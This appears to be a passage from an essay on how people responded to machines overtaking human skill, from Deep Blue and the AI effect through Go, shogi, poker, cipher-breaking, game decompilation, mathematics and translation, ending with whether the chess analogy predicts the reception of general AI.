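The columnist Charles Krauthammer made one of the most alarmed arguments, in Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). He concentrated on the second game, in which Kasparov had kept the position closed so that calculation would count for less. Deep Blue won anyway, and grandmasters said they would have taken its play for a person's. Krauthammer concluded that it had passed the Turing test for chess. (In the Turing test, a judge puts questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.)

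Because IBM's programmers hadn't tried to imitate human thought, Krauthammer thought that enough calculation had somehow turned into judgement. He reasoned that if this could happen in chess, it could happen elsewhere. He expected general intelligence to take perhaps decades and self-awareness a few centuries.

Krauthammer inferred a lot from one game. The grandmasters knew which side was the machine, so the test wasn't blind. Schaeffer and Plaat also found that search depth was enough to explain Deep Blue's best move. But Krauthammer's general point, that abilities may emerge from computation that nobody designed to imitate them, didn't depend on this example.

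### Who predicted the end of chess?

Predictions printed in 1997 that chess would die are hard to find, though people who take reassurance from the game's history often say that commentators at the time expected it to. Kasparov recalled such predictions in 2010 but didn't say who had made them.

Ten days after the match, Chabris, then or formerly editor of the *American Chess Journal*, wrote that chess was "more popular than ever, especially among young people" and was entering an exciting new era. Weber's match report and McDermott's essay don't discuss whether people would stop playing. Neither does Krauthammer, although he was frightened enough to end by warning about machines that surpass people in logic and feel nothing.

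The fears that did reach print were mostly about the standing of the human mind. Later writers may have turned these into a prediction about chess, which is easier to check and turned out to be wrong. Kasparov also remembers people expecting a computer to solve chess, that is, to prove the result of perfect play from the starting position. That could have spoiled the game more directly than a strong opponent, but it hasn't happened.

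A handful of British and American articles can't prove that nobody predicted the end of chess. Players may well have predicted it in clubs, on television or in online forums. A search of newspapers and chess magazines from 1996 to 1998 could settle whether the prediction was common in print. Until then, it is reasonable to believe Kasparov that some people made the prediction, but not that everyone did.

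The survival of chess is more surprising if most experts had confidently predicted its end, and their mistake would then be a reason to doubt similar predictions about other activities. A mistake made by only a few people would be weak evidence about how reliable such warnings are.

### Very fast fruit flies

AI researchers had a different complaint, that they had learned too little from the winning machine. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, called the game the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Drosophila are fruit flies, which are simple and convenient for geneticists to study, and what geneticists learn from them about heredity applies to other species. Chess was supposed to be a similarly convenient way to study thought, with lessons that applied beyond the game.

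Ensmenger argues that researchers settled on chess largely because players had already developed written notation, ratings and tournaments. The notation gave programmers thousands of games in a form a computer could store. Ratings and tournaments let them show progress every year, while researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable measure. Evidence of progress was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding.

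But judging chess programs by their results favored fast search, which was easy to program and improved with every new generation of computers. By the mid-1970s almost everyone had therefore given up on more selective methods. As Ensmenger puts it, "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared." Some specialists regretted this well before Deep Blue. In 1989 Schaeffer and a colleague, Mikhail Donskoy, described the dominance of search as AI's "fall from grace".

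John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the complaint famous in *AI as Sport*, a book review published in *Science* a month after the 1997 match. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if scientists had spent their time breeding flies to race. They would have learned a little, he wrote, but their main product would have been "very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy described three habits of human players that he thought programs would need for problems harder than chess:

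1. People consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, but sometimes discarded good moves, so programmers had computers examine everything instead.
2. People who find that a move fails in one position don't waste time on it in a similar one. An early Soviet program could do this, but the programs of 1997 might reject the same move millions of times.
3. People divide the board into parts, such as the two wings, and analyse them somewhat separately.

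He illustrated the last habit with an imaginary board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play on it almost as well as on a normal board, while existing programs would face too many moves to search deeply. He also wanted tournaments to limit computing power severely, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to compete on ideas.

He was right that a program could reach champion level with much less computing, as Pocket Fritz later did on a phone, but programmers got there without his tournaments. Those who simply wanted to win had dropped the first habit on his list while it was unreliable, and they returned to it once it worked.

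Geneticists found a second use for the fruit fly when they began studying whole populations. Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess had "no such second act," but six years later DeepMind used chess to test AlphaZero's general learning method.

### Pride or learning?

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Commentators noticed it at the time. The Economist (1997) remarked that people were moving the goalposts "once again". A year earlier, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo had asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without triggering an audit.

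In 1950 Claude Shannon, whose design Deep Blue followed, wrote that a successful chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Most commentators in 1997 narrowed it. They may have wanted to protect human pride, or they may have learned something true about chess.

Probability shows how the second explanation would work. Suppose someone isn't sure whether a machine has general ability or is narrow, meaning good at only one task. When the machine beats the champion, the odds that it is general should change as follows:

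new odds = old odds × P(win | general) / P(win | narrow)

Someone in 1979 might have given a general machine a 90 per cent chance of winning and a narrow one a 1 per cent chance. A win would then multiply the odds of general ability by 90. If this person later learned how Deep Blue works and raised the narrow machine's chance to 90 per cent, the two chances would be equal. It would then be entirely reasonable to change the standard and stop treating a win as evidence of general ability.

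The same calculation explains how Hofstadter could lower his opinion of chess without lowering his opinion of Kasparov. People can't examine millions of positions a second, so a person who plays superbly must be doing it some other way, and their play can be evidence of an ability that an equally strong machine may lack.

Several facts favour the learning explanation. Deep Blue was narrow, and McDermott pointed out that it couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. Some critics hadn't changed their standard. Newell, Simon and a colleague had written in 1958 that a program should choose good moves for the right reasons, and the philosopher John Searle, who compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, had long maintained that intelligence required consciousness. McCarthy had spent his career trying to make machines intelligent, so he had no obvious wish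 to protect human pride, though he did have his own approach to defend.

The new view of chess also led to the prediction that programs like Deep Blue would do badly at Go. If Deep Blue had won by search, the same method should struggle in a game with up to 361 moves in each position, compared with about 40 in chess. McCarthy made this argument in 1997, and the prediction held up for years. In 2011 Ensmenger still rated the best Go programs no higher than advanced amateurs. DeepMind later needed a different method to beat the best professionals.

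But pride, or something like it, seems to have affected some of the arguments. Hofstadter's new dividing line was music and literature, which he said required a soul. He also hoped machines would not cross that line, saying he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer produced either at an artistic level.

Davis called Hofstadter's forecast disproved but argued that it was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, which Deep Blue couldn't do. Davis added that this point would stand even if the next machine won. That protected the argument from the 1997 result, but it also meant the 1996 result had never been much evidence for it.

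The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did something similar in the 1960s. He ridiculed chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers then arranged for him to play a newer program, and it beat him. Ensmenger considers that defeat irrelevant to Dreyfus's wider criticism of AI, which is fair, but by the same reasoning the ten-year-old's win was irrelevant to it too.

McDermott agreed that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, because it could do only one thing, but he rejected the popular argument that it wasn't intelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that aren't themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron in Kasparov's brain didn't understand chess either. When people told him that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew, since most of what happens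 in a mind is unconscious.

Hofstadter argued that a machine can win at chess without thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, writing that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. They accepted the same facts about the machine but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to the result or to the process that produces it.

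Simon, who had a stake in AI's success, also reinterpreted the result, adjusting his standard in the machine's favour. In his 1958 paper, he had valued chess programs for simulating human thought, which Deep Blue's designers never tried to do. But in 1996 he said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking," because it could recognise and discard useless moves.

The learning explanation has more support for chess, but it is less clear how far it extends beyond chess. "It only searches" was a reason to discount Deep Blue, but it fits AlphaGo much less well, because AlphaGo learned much of its judgement from games. Yet Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, finds a near-consensus in critical writing on AI that systems based on deep learning aren't intelligent at all. The critics may have good new reasons. But people have reached the same conclusion about two very different kinds of machine,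 so they might have reached it about any machine.

### Whether the calm came back

By 2005, as Hsu said, the press had lost interest in matches between people and chess computers, but it was still interested in machines beating champions at other games. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 was on the front page of the New York Times, and people in China followed it intensely, according to Curran, Sun and Hong (2020).

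*Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares newspapers, broadcasts and documentaries about Deep Blue's 1997 match and AlphaGo's 2016 match. IBM and the media presented the first as a struggle between humanity and an obscure, humanlike opponent. DeepMind and the media described the second as a fruitful collaboration with a transparent machine that was not like a person. Bory shows that both companies used the matches to promote their products, so the friendlier story may owe as much to better publicity as to the public growing used to losing. The study compares only two events and doesn't measure how audiences reacted.

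Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of New York Times articles for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. The amount of coverage rose sharply from 2009, and the articles expressed more worry about loss of control, ethics and jobs in the last years of the period, so the quiet after Deep Blue didn't last. However, one newspaper's articles can't show what the public thought, and their optimism may reflect how often reporters interview the people who build the technology.

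The Pew Research Center polls adults in the United States on how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited. The share was 38 per cent in 2022 and jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to millions of people. It was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, as Pew reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

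The results stayed level for two years after the jump, which could mean that people were getting used to AI or that they had settled into being worried. The survey question can't show which, because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel or how often they think about AI. It also covers AI in daily life, so the answers aren't comparable to reactions to one chess match. The series starts in 2021, so it can't show whether Americans were calmer about AI in 1997, or whether most of them had thought much about it.

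## Other games and skills that machines have overtaken

Chess is only one case, and people may cite it so often because it turned out well. A fairer test is to compare other activities with chess on the same four points: how far machines lead, whether people kept taking part, whether rank among people kept its value, and how long the public stayed interested. Go, shogi and poker mostly resemble chess, although Go has been losing players. Activities other than games resemble it less. In autumn 2026, new AI models took over much of the work in two difficult hobbies, and some of the hobbyists no longer saw the point of doing them.

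### Go since AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and a later version beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Machines went from first beating a top player in a match to clearly surpassing humans in little more than a year in Go, compared with about ten years in chess.

Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one again, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". AI was probably not his only reason, since younger players had overtaken him and he had quarrelled with the national Go association. Chess players usually leave engines out when they ask who is best, but Lee counted the machine as a rival, so being first among people meant less to him.

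Ten years after AlphaGo, the best human Go players can still earn a good living from sponsored prizes. Shin Jin-seo, now the world's top-ranked player, had by 2023 won more than a billion won (roughly $750,000) in prizes in each of four successive years, according to asiae.co.kr's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*. In June 2026 China's Wang Xinghao won 300 million won in the 31st LG Cup, an international tournament, and the runner-up took 100 million, as Star News Korea (2026) reported.

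The number of ordinary players is less encouraging. Japan's annual *Leisure White Paper* survey estimated that about 6 million people played Go in 2010, 2.5 million in 2015 and 1.3 million in 2022. The decline began before AlphaGo and continued after it, though it slowed from about 16 per cent a year to 9 per cent.

South Korea's Go following was also ageing well before 2016. In 2024 Myongji University decided to close its Go studies department, which opened in 1997 and was the only one in the world. Chinese officials say their country has tens of millions of players and that the number is growing, largely through children's classes. These officials' job is to promote the game, so their figures are weaker evidence than a survey.

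Go players, like chess players, soon had free superhuman programs to train with, but only chess then had a worldwide boom. This supports the view that the boom came mostly from lockdowns, television and streaming rather than from engines.

### The 2026 match against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by two games to one in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, from that September, calls the result a surprising and encouraging sign of human capabilities, but the headline omits that the match was played with a handicap.

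In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Shin had two, worth a lead of about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move once those ran out. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Even so, Shin resigned the first game. He had hoped to win all three but now thought a single win would be hard. In the second game, he chose an opening that settles much of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4½ points. He won the third by 11½ points, according to 권 (2026) in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

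If two stones are worth 17 points, KataGo won back about 12 of those points in the second game and about 5 in the third. The difference in skill may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety. Three games are too few to determine the right handicap, but they suggest the world's best player needs about two stones, along with much more time, to have an even chance.

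Shin was also not the first person to beat a strong Go program after AlphaGo. In his 2019 farewell match against the Korean program HanDol, Lee won a game with a two-stone handicap, though he lost the other two. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without a handicap against a bot running KataGo. He used a trick, found by another program, that makes KataGo overlook a threat to one of its large groups. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, claims only that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and mentions his two-stone handicap.

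The tone of the Korean coverage changed quickly. After the first game, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) described AI as a wall that even Shin couldn't get over. Five days later, in the same newspaper, 권 saw hope for "human intelligence". In 2016 a win by the machine had been front-page news abroad. By 2026 people accepted the machine's superiority so completely that they were surprised when a human won with a large head start. PC Gamer's report came more than six weeks after the match.

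### Shogi and its teenage star

In 2005 the Japan Shogi Association, the game's governing body, barred its professionals from playing programs in public without permission. It later allowed a series of official matches, which professionals began to lose in 2013. In 2017 the program Ponanza won both games against Amahiko Satō, who held the Meijin, one of shogi's most prestigious titles, and the organisers ended the series.

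Public attention had already shifted to Sōta Fujii, who turned professional in 2016, aged 14, and won his first 29 official games, a record. By October 2023 he held all eight major titles. The *Leisure White Paper*'s estimate of the number of shogi players rose from about 5.3 million in 2015 to 7 million in 2017, the year of both Ponanza's victory and Fujii's streak. By 2022 it had fallen below 5 million, even though Fujii kept winning.

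The shogi player Sota Fujii trains with engines, and viewers of his games see an engine's estimate of each side's chances on the screen. As in chess, machines are far ahead of humans, a title still makes its holder famous, and the press lost interest in matches against computers. But participation in shogi depended more on one popular player than on machines.

Shogi also had a cheating scandal. In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura, a leading professional, shortly before he was to play for a major title, because opponents suspected him of consulting a program on his phone when he left the board. He lost his place in the title match. An independent panel found no evidence of cheating. The association's president resigned, and the association later compensated Miura.

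### Poker, where hidden help costs money

In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Two years later Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables, the more common form of the game. Players can now study with commercial programs called solvers, which compute strategies that are very hard to exploit.

A chess player who unknowingly meets an engine loses some rating points. A poker player loses money, and the amount is easy to work out because players win only what others lose. For a table of six, with results w₁ to w₆ and a fee r that goes to the house,

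w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅ + w₆ = −r

If the fee for the whole table is 5 big blinds per 100 hands, six equally good people would each lose about 0.8 on average. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.) If a program replaced one of them and won 5 big blinds per 100 hands, roughly what Pluribus achieved against professionals, the other five would lose 10 between them, or 2 each. A single hidden program would therefore more than double the average person's losses, and it would presumably win more against ordinary players.

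Weak players have good reason to leave an online poker site if they suspect that programs are common there, and stronger players, who profit from weak players' losses, would have to follow. Sites ban help from programs during play, which players call real-time assistance, and confiscate winnings from anyone they catch using it. In 2020 GGPoker, one of the largest sites, closed 13 accounts and took back more than $1 million.

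Live poker is easier to protect from computer help, though it is still vulnerable. At the final table of the 2024 World Series of Poker main event, the eventual winner talked between hands with friends who had a laptop beside the stage. Other players objected, and the organisers tightened the rules on electronic devices for the next year.

People still want to play poker. The World Series of Poker main event had 10,043 entries in 2023 and 10,112 in 2024, both above the previous record of 8,773 from 2006. These figures don't cover online poker, where the threat is greater and nobody publishes comparable counts. Rank also means something slightly different in poker, because players can live on their winnings whether or not anyone admires them, while a chess rating has value only because others recognise it.

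### Cipher-breaking

Old archives contain many letters in cipher that nobody can read. Amateurs around the world have tried for years to solve them, and Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of those still unsolved. Since mid-September 2026, people using AI have solved most of the ciphers on that list, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times.

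One of the solvers, a 27-year-old AI engineer named Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Its roughly two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters gave the positions of French and allied troops. The model broke the cipher in six hours. Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, and asked Tomokiyo to verify the answer.

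Church was delighted. Tomokiyo was excited too, but had "mixed feelings" because AI seemed to have solved such difficult problems so easily. A fellow code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." Some hard ciphers remain unsolved, mostly because there is too little related material to help a model, and Tomokiyo thinks they could stay that way for years.

Historians had different reasons for wanting the ciphers broken. A historian who wanted to know where Napoleon's allies were in 1809 has lost nothing if a machine finds out. Church points out that historians often left enciphered letters alone because the work took too long and they had more important problems. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) wants many more such results and urges AI companies to work with historians.

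Breen also says that current models are suited to problems that experts have already identified, with data online and solutions that anyone can check. Tomokiyo's list of the best unsolved puzzles met all these conditions, though he had compiled it to help other amateurs.

Chess has no equivalent of this loss, because two people can still start a new game even though an engine could beat them both. Once somebody publishes the solution to a historical cipher, nobody else can be the first to break it. Amateurs could set each other new ciphers and ban AI, but solving these wouldn't reveal lost historical messages, such as a general's orders.

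### Game decompilation

Players buy a video game as machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. In decompilation, volunteers write readable source code that does the same thing. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, their source code must convert back into exactly the original machine code. A volunteer rewrites one small piece, compares the result with the original, and keeps adjusting until the two match. A team used to need years to finish a moderately large game.

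The website decomp.dev showed how much of each game volunteers had decompiled. On 15 October 2026 its administrator, known as Encounter, announced that it would close because AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The site is closing in stages (焦生肉, 2026, *AI利用による悪用を防ぎきれない…ゲームの“合法”リバースエンジニアリングコミュニティが段階的に活動終了*).

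Encounter says AI can speed up the work a great deal with the right guidance, but objects to how some people have used it. Some copied a half-finished project, had AI finish it and released it as their own, without helping the volunteers who had done the hard part. Others rushed out barely working versions of a game while the original team was still decompiling it. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports that "bad actors" abused open projects.

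The site's progress figures also lost their meaning. Encounter had designed them to make the work a kind of game, in which watching a percentage rise was fun because "every fraction of a percent took real human effort". When AI could raise the percentage without much effort, the figures became "a hollow numbers game", and Encounter chose to stop. Results in top-level correspondence chess lost their meaning in a similar way, but the federation has kept its championship going.

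A ban on AI would have been hard to enforce. Volunteers work at home over months, and the finished code doesn't reveal whether a person or AI wrote it. Chess websites, by contrast, have thousands of moves from each player that they can test for computer help. Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects were led by people and which were mostly done by AI.

Yet Koebler describes a flood of new projects on Reddit, which suggests that more decompilation is going on than ever. Many people never cared much for the puzzle. Players who race through games want to find glitches, others want to change a game or run it on a new machine, and archivists want to recover lost code. AI serves all of them well, but it hurt the people who decompiled for the challenge or the companionship.

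### Mathematics in late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it within a day.

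Alpöge began as a partner in the work, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He published only a four-page summary alongside the code. An AI-written draft of the full argument ran to 250,000 pages, and *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that he considered it "slop" and thought it wrong to dump it on other mathematicians.

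Mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, in the 25 years before 2026. Pagel (2026) counts two more solved in 2026, both with AI's help, in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, which she calls "an existential crisis of a post".

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) takes his precedent from Go rather than chess. He suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. Go professionals learned from such moves, but mathematicians will find it harder to learn from the proof, because a game of Go is a few hundred moves long, while the proof is 17 million lines of Lean that nobody has read through.

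Kevin Buzzard, a British mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." De Toffoli and Duede make a similar complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that the AI results therefore fall short.

Mathematicians wanted to understand proofs, as well as be certain of them, long before AI could prove anything difficult. In 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, they complained in much the same way as De Toffoli and Duede. So this complaint may not be another case of the AI effect, even though it looks like one. The proof De Toffoli and Duede discuss is known to be correct, but they find that it doesn't provide understanding. It seems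 more natural to say that than to say that it isn't a proof.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026, which McBurnett quotes. He said that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being the "first" to solve a problem and give more credit for explaining, checking and simplifying results, until each has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Cutts makes the related point that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI may now take over as the telescope.

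Being first to prove a theorem is a positional good, and mathematicians have used it to decide who gets jobs and prizes. A mathematics journal can't reserve that distinction for humans, as a chess tournament can, because a proof is equally correct whoever finds it, and few readers would want a journal to reject a true theorem because a machine proved it. The International Mathematical Olympiad is much more like chess. School students solve its problems in a supervised hall without computers, so their medals still rank them against one another, although AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

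Two weeks is far too short to tell whether fewer people will study mathematics or universities will hire fewer mathematicians. Tao describes a culture he would like to see, which may not be the one that develops. The essays also come from people who felt strongly enough to write one, and mathematicians who are simply pleased to know the answer may have had less to say.

### Translation as paid work

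Translators have faced machine competition for longer than most professions. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Translator employment grew more slowly where people adopted Google Translate faster. The study estimates that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs.

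The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 75,000 interpreters and translators in 2024, so the missing jobs would have made the occupation more than a third larger. The estimate depends on the places being otherwise similar, and the official count mixes translators with interpreters, who work with speech and have so far been harder to replace. Most of the period was before ChatGPT. The occupation still grew in those years, but much less than the demand for translation would suggest.

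More recent evidence is worse for translators, though less reliable. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members, and 36 per cent of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI. People who had lost work were probably more likely to reply.

This did not require a machine to beat the world's best translator. The condition given earlier for buying the human version of a game, e > q + d, shows why. Suppose a person charges $150 to translate a short manual and a machine charges almost nothing, so d is about 150. The buyer values the machine's version at $60 less, so q is −60. If the buyer doesn't care who did the work, e is 0, which is less than q + d, or about 90. The buyer therefore chooses the machine even though its translation is clearly worse. The buyer would choose the person only if the machine's mistakes could cost more than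 $150, as they easily could in a contract.

Translators can still earn distinction in literature. The International Booker Prize, for fiction translated into English, splits its £50,000 equally between author and translator. But the prize goes to only one book a year, and most translators earn their living from texts whose readers never learn the translator's name.

### What separates the cases

The table compares the seven activities on the same four points as chess.

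| Activity | Machine lead | Participation | Rank among people | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | About two stones over the best player | Falling in Japan since before AlphaGo | Kept its value for most professionals | Peaked in 2016 |
| Shogi | Past the champions by 2017 | Rose briefly, then fell | Kept its value | Moved to a human star |
| Poker | Past professionals by 2019 | Record live entries; online unclear | Kept live, at risk online | Brief |
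| Cipher-breaking | Most of a long list solved in weeks | Newcomers arriving | Being first means less | Some, in 2026 |
| Decompilation | Far faster than volunteers | More projects, less teamwork | Progress figures lost their meaning | Mostly specialist press |
| Mathematics | Proofs that people had not found | Too early to tell | Being first in doubt | Intense |
| Translation | Often worse, but far cheaper | Fewer new jobs | Matters mainly in literature | Low |

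Whether people wanted the contest or the result best explains why human professionals lost work to machines in some fields and not in others. Go fans, like chess fans, want to see which player wins, and Go professionals still play for large prizes even though machines are far stronger. Someone with a manual to translate wants the finished text, and translators lost work even though machines often translated worse than they did. The size of the machine's lead therefore explains little.

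The two hobbies fit less neatly because people wanted different things from the same work. Code-breakers and many decompilers enjoyed the search, while historians and gamers were waiting for the result. Once AI could supply it, the historians and gamers had no reason to hold back for the sake of those who enjoyed the search. Mathematicians are in a similar position, except that many of them wanted both the search and the result. So far they have neither the satisfaction of having found the Riemann proof nor an explanation of it that they can follow.

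## Does the chess pattern predict the reception of general AI?

The difference between wanting a contest and wanting a result is a problem for anyone who applies the chess analogy to general AI. (General AI means systems that can do most intellectual work, not just one task.) The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People kept playing chess, and kept caring who was champion, after machines became far stronger.
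2. They did so because they value human performance for its own sake.
3. Most human activities are like chess in this respect.
4. Therefore, people will absorb general AI in a similar way.

The first premise holds up well and the second holds up in part. The third fails for most paid work, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### The people who make the argument

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the chess analogy at Davos in January 2024. Whiting (2024), in *Davos 2024*, quotes him as saying that "chess has never been more popular than it is now" and that "almost no-one watches two AIs play each other". He expected people with better tools to remain "very focused on each other".

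In October 2025, Altman applied the idea to poetry in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview on Conversations with Tyler. When the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that AI would ever write a poem worth ten out of ten, Altman replied, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care." He thought readers would care that a person had written a poem, just as the best chess players "really care about beating the other human". The Decoder reports his related bet that human-made content "goes up in value dramatically" as AI content spreads.

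In an interview, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used chess to explain why AI would remain a tool. He predicted that people would be "extremely disinterested in things where there aren't humans in the loop". *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024), a blog post that quotes the interview, criticises the analogy.

Writing in Persuasion in 2023, Francisco Toro used chess to predict how AI would affect professional skill. He said that AI had "turbocharged" human mastery of chess rather than displacing it, as people had feared. He expected the lawyers, doctors, engineers and writers of 2050 to be much better than today's because they would work closely with AI. He thought being good at a profession would come to mean getting the most out of AI.

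Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, imagines a similar future without relying on chess. In his essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he lists "competition of every sort" among the things that may occupy people once machines do most of the work. Unlike Toro, he expects a great many professions to disappear. In his forecast, people could go on painting, playing and arguing even when nobody needs to pay them for it.

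Kasparov blurs that distinction when he jokes, in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), that he was the AI era's "first knowledge worker to lose their job to a machine". He lost a match but kept his job. He received the loser's $400,000, remained champion for three more years and was still the top-rated player when he retired in 2005. No organiser hired Deep Blue in his place. A translator whose client switches to a machine loses the income from that work.

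Kasparov remains hopeful about AI, mostly because of what it can produce. He cites self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers, earlier detection of cancer and personalised cancer vaccines. In each case people benefit from the result, whether a person or a machine achieves it. These examples therefore give reason to doubt that most activities resemble chess.

### What survived in chess

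Chess and its titles survived, but engines took over much of the ordinary work within chess. Strong players used to rely on other strong players, called seconds, to analyse positions for them. Sam Kahn, in his reply to Toro in Persuasion, points out that grandmasters now train with computers instead. Toro says that computers soon made Kasparov unnecessary to Magnus Carlsen's training. Players still hire seconds for title matches, but engines do most of the calculating.

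Even within chess, people preferred a machine when they wanted a result and a human when they wanted a contest. A grandmaster uses Stockfish to find the best move in a position but needs a human opponent for a title match.

Toro concedes that a generation of elite players lost out when machines made their expertise redundant. As evidence, he notes that nine of the world's top ten players in 2023 were born after 1987. But all nine were under 36, and chess players have long reached their best by about 35, so the list might have looked similar without engines. The studies of Go, in which younger professionals gained more from the new programs, are better evidence for his point.

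The second premise explains some parts of chess's survival better than others. People who follow a title match seem to want a human winner, but someone who plays a few fast games on a phone may simply enjoy them, whether or not they value human performance. Polgar and Rubik similarly point out that robots solve puzzles more efficiently, but unscrambling a Rubik's Cube is still a pleasure.

People can keep up a hobby because they enjoy it, however good machines get at it. Enjoyment protects few jobs, though, because clients pay someone such as an accountant for the work, whether or not the accountant enjoys it.

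### When buyers want the result

Substitution occurs when a buyer or employer chooses machine output over human work. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey cut 40 per cent of the staff at Block, his financial technology company, and told shareholders that AI had changed what it means to run a company, as Fortune (2026) reported. His explanation doesn't prove that AI replaced those people, because a company that had hired too many would also prefer to credit new technology. But Block's customers want their payments to go through and have no obvious reason to care how many people work there.

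Scott would reply that people want humans involved. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* gives cheap clothes, eggs from caged hens and self-service checkouts as counterexamples. Many people say they dislike how companies produce these things or whom they put out of work, yet the products sell well. The blog post does expect theatre, live music and sport to follow the same pattern as chess, because their audiences pay to see people perform.

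The economist Daniel Susskind gives a more careful account of what work people might keep. He separates the outcome of a task from the process of doing it, and asks why someone might want a human process even if a machine's outcome were better. One reason is achievement, and he thinks chess survived because people enjoy seeing someone push against human limits. Another is aesthetic, since part of the wonder of the Sistine Chapel ceiling is that a person painted it, and some buyers feel the same about a hand-tailored suit. A third is empathy. A dying patient may want someone to feel their suffering, not just recognise it and respond correctly.

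Those are all preferences. Susskind adds that people also have moral reasons for thinking a human ought to do some tasks, whether or not anyone would enjoy it more. Many believe, for example, that a human should sentence criminals and decide whether to fire a weapon.

He also explains how each kind of reason could weaken. Preferences compete with other things people want, and few patients would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the AI became. Tastes can also change, and people may come to admire work because a machine made it. Moral reasons are more likely to last if they don't depend on results. The belief that only a person may judge another person doesn't depend on how well AI performs, but someone who wants a human judge because humans explain their decisions better will have to reconsider once AI explains them better.

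Altman seems to accept the distinction when he talks about business. In his Conversations with Tyler interview, he told Cowen that people trust other people more than AI even when they shouldn't: "The AI doctor is better, but you want the human." But he also said he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI chief executive, and he thought AI could be running most of a significant division within a few years. If the AI made better decisions, he didn't expect the company to keep a person in charge just because people prefer to watch human executives.

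### A market where most producers refuse

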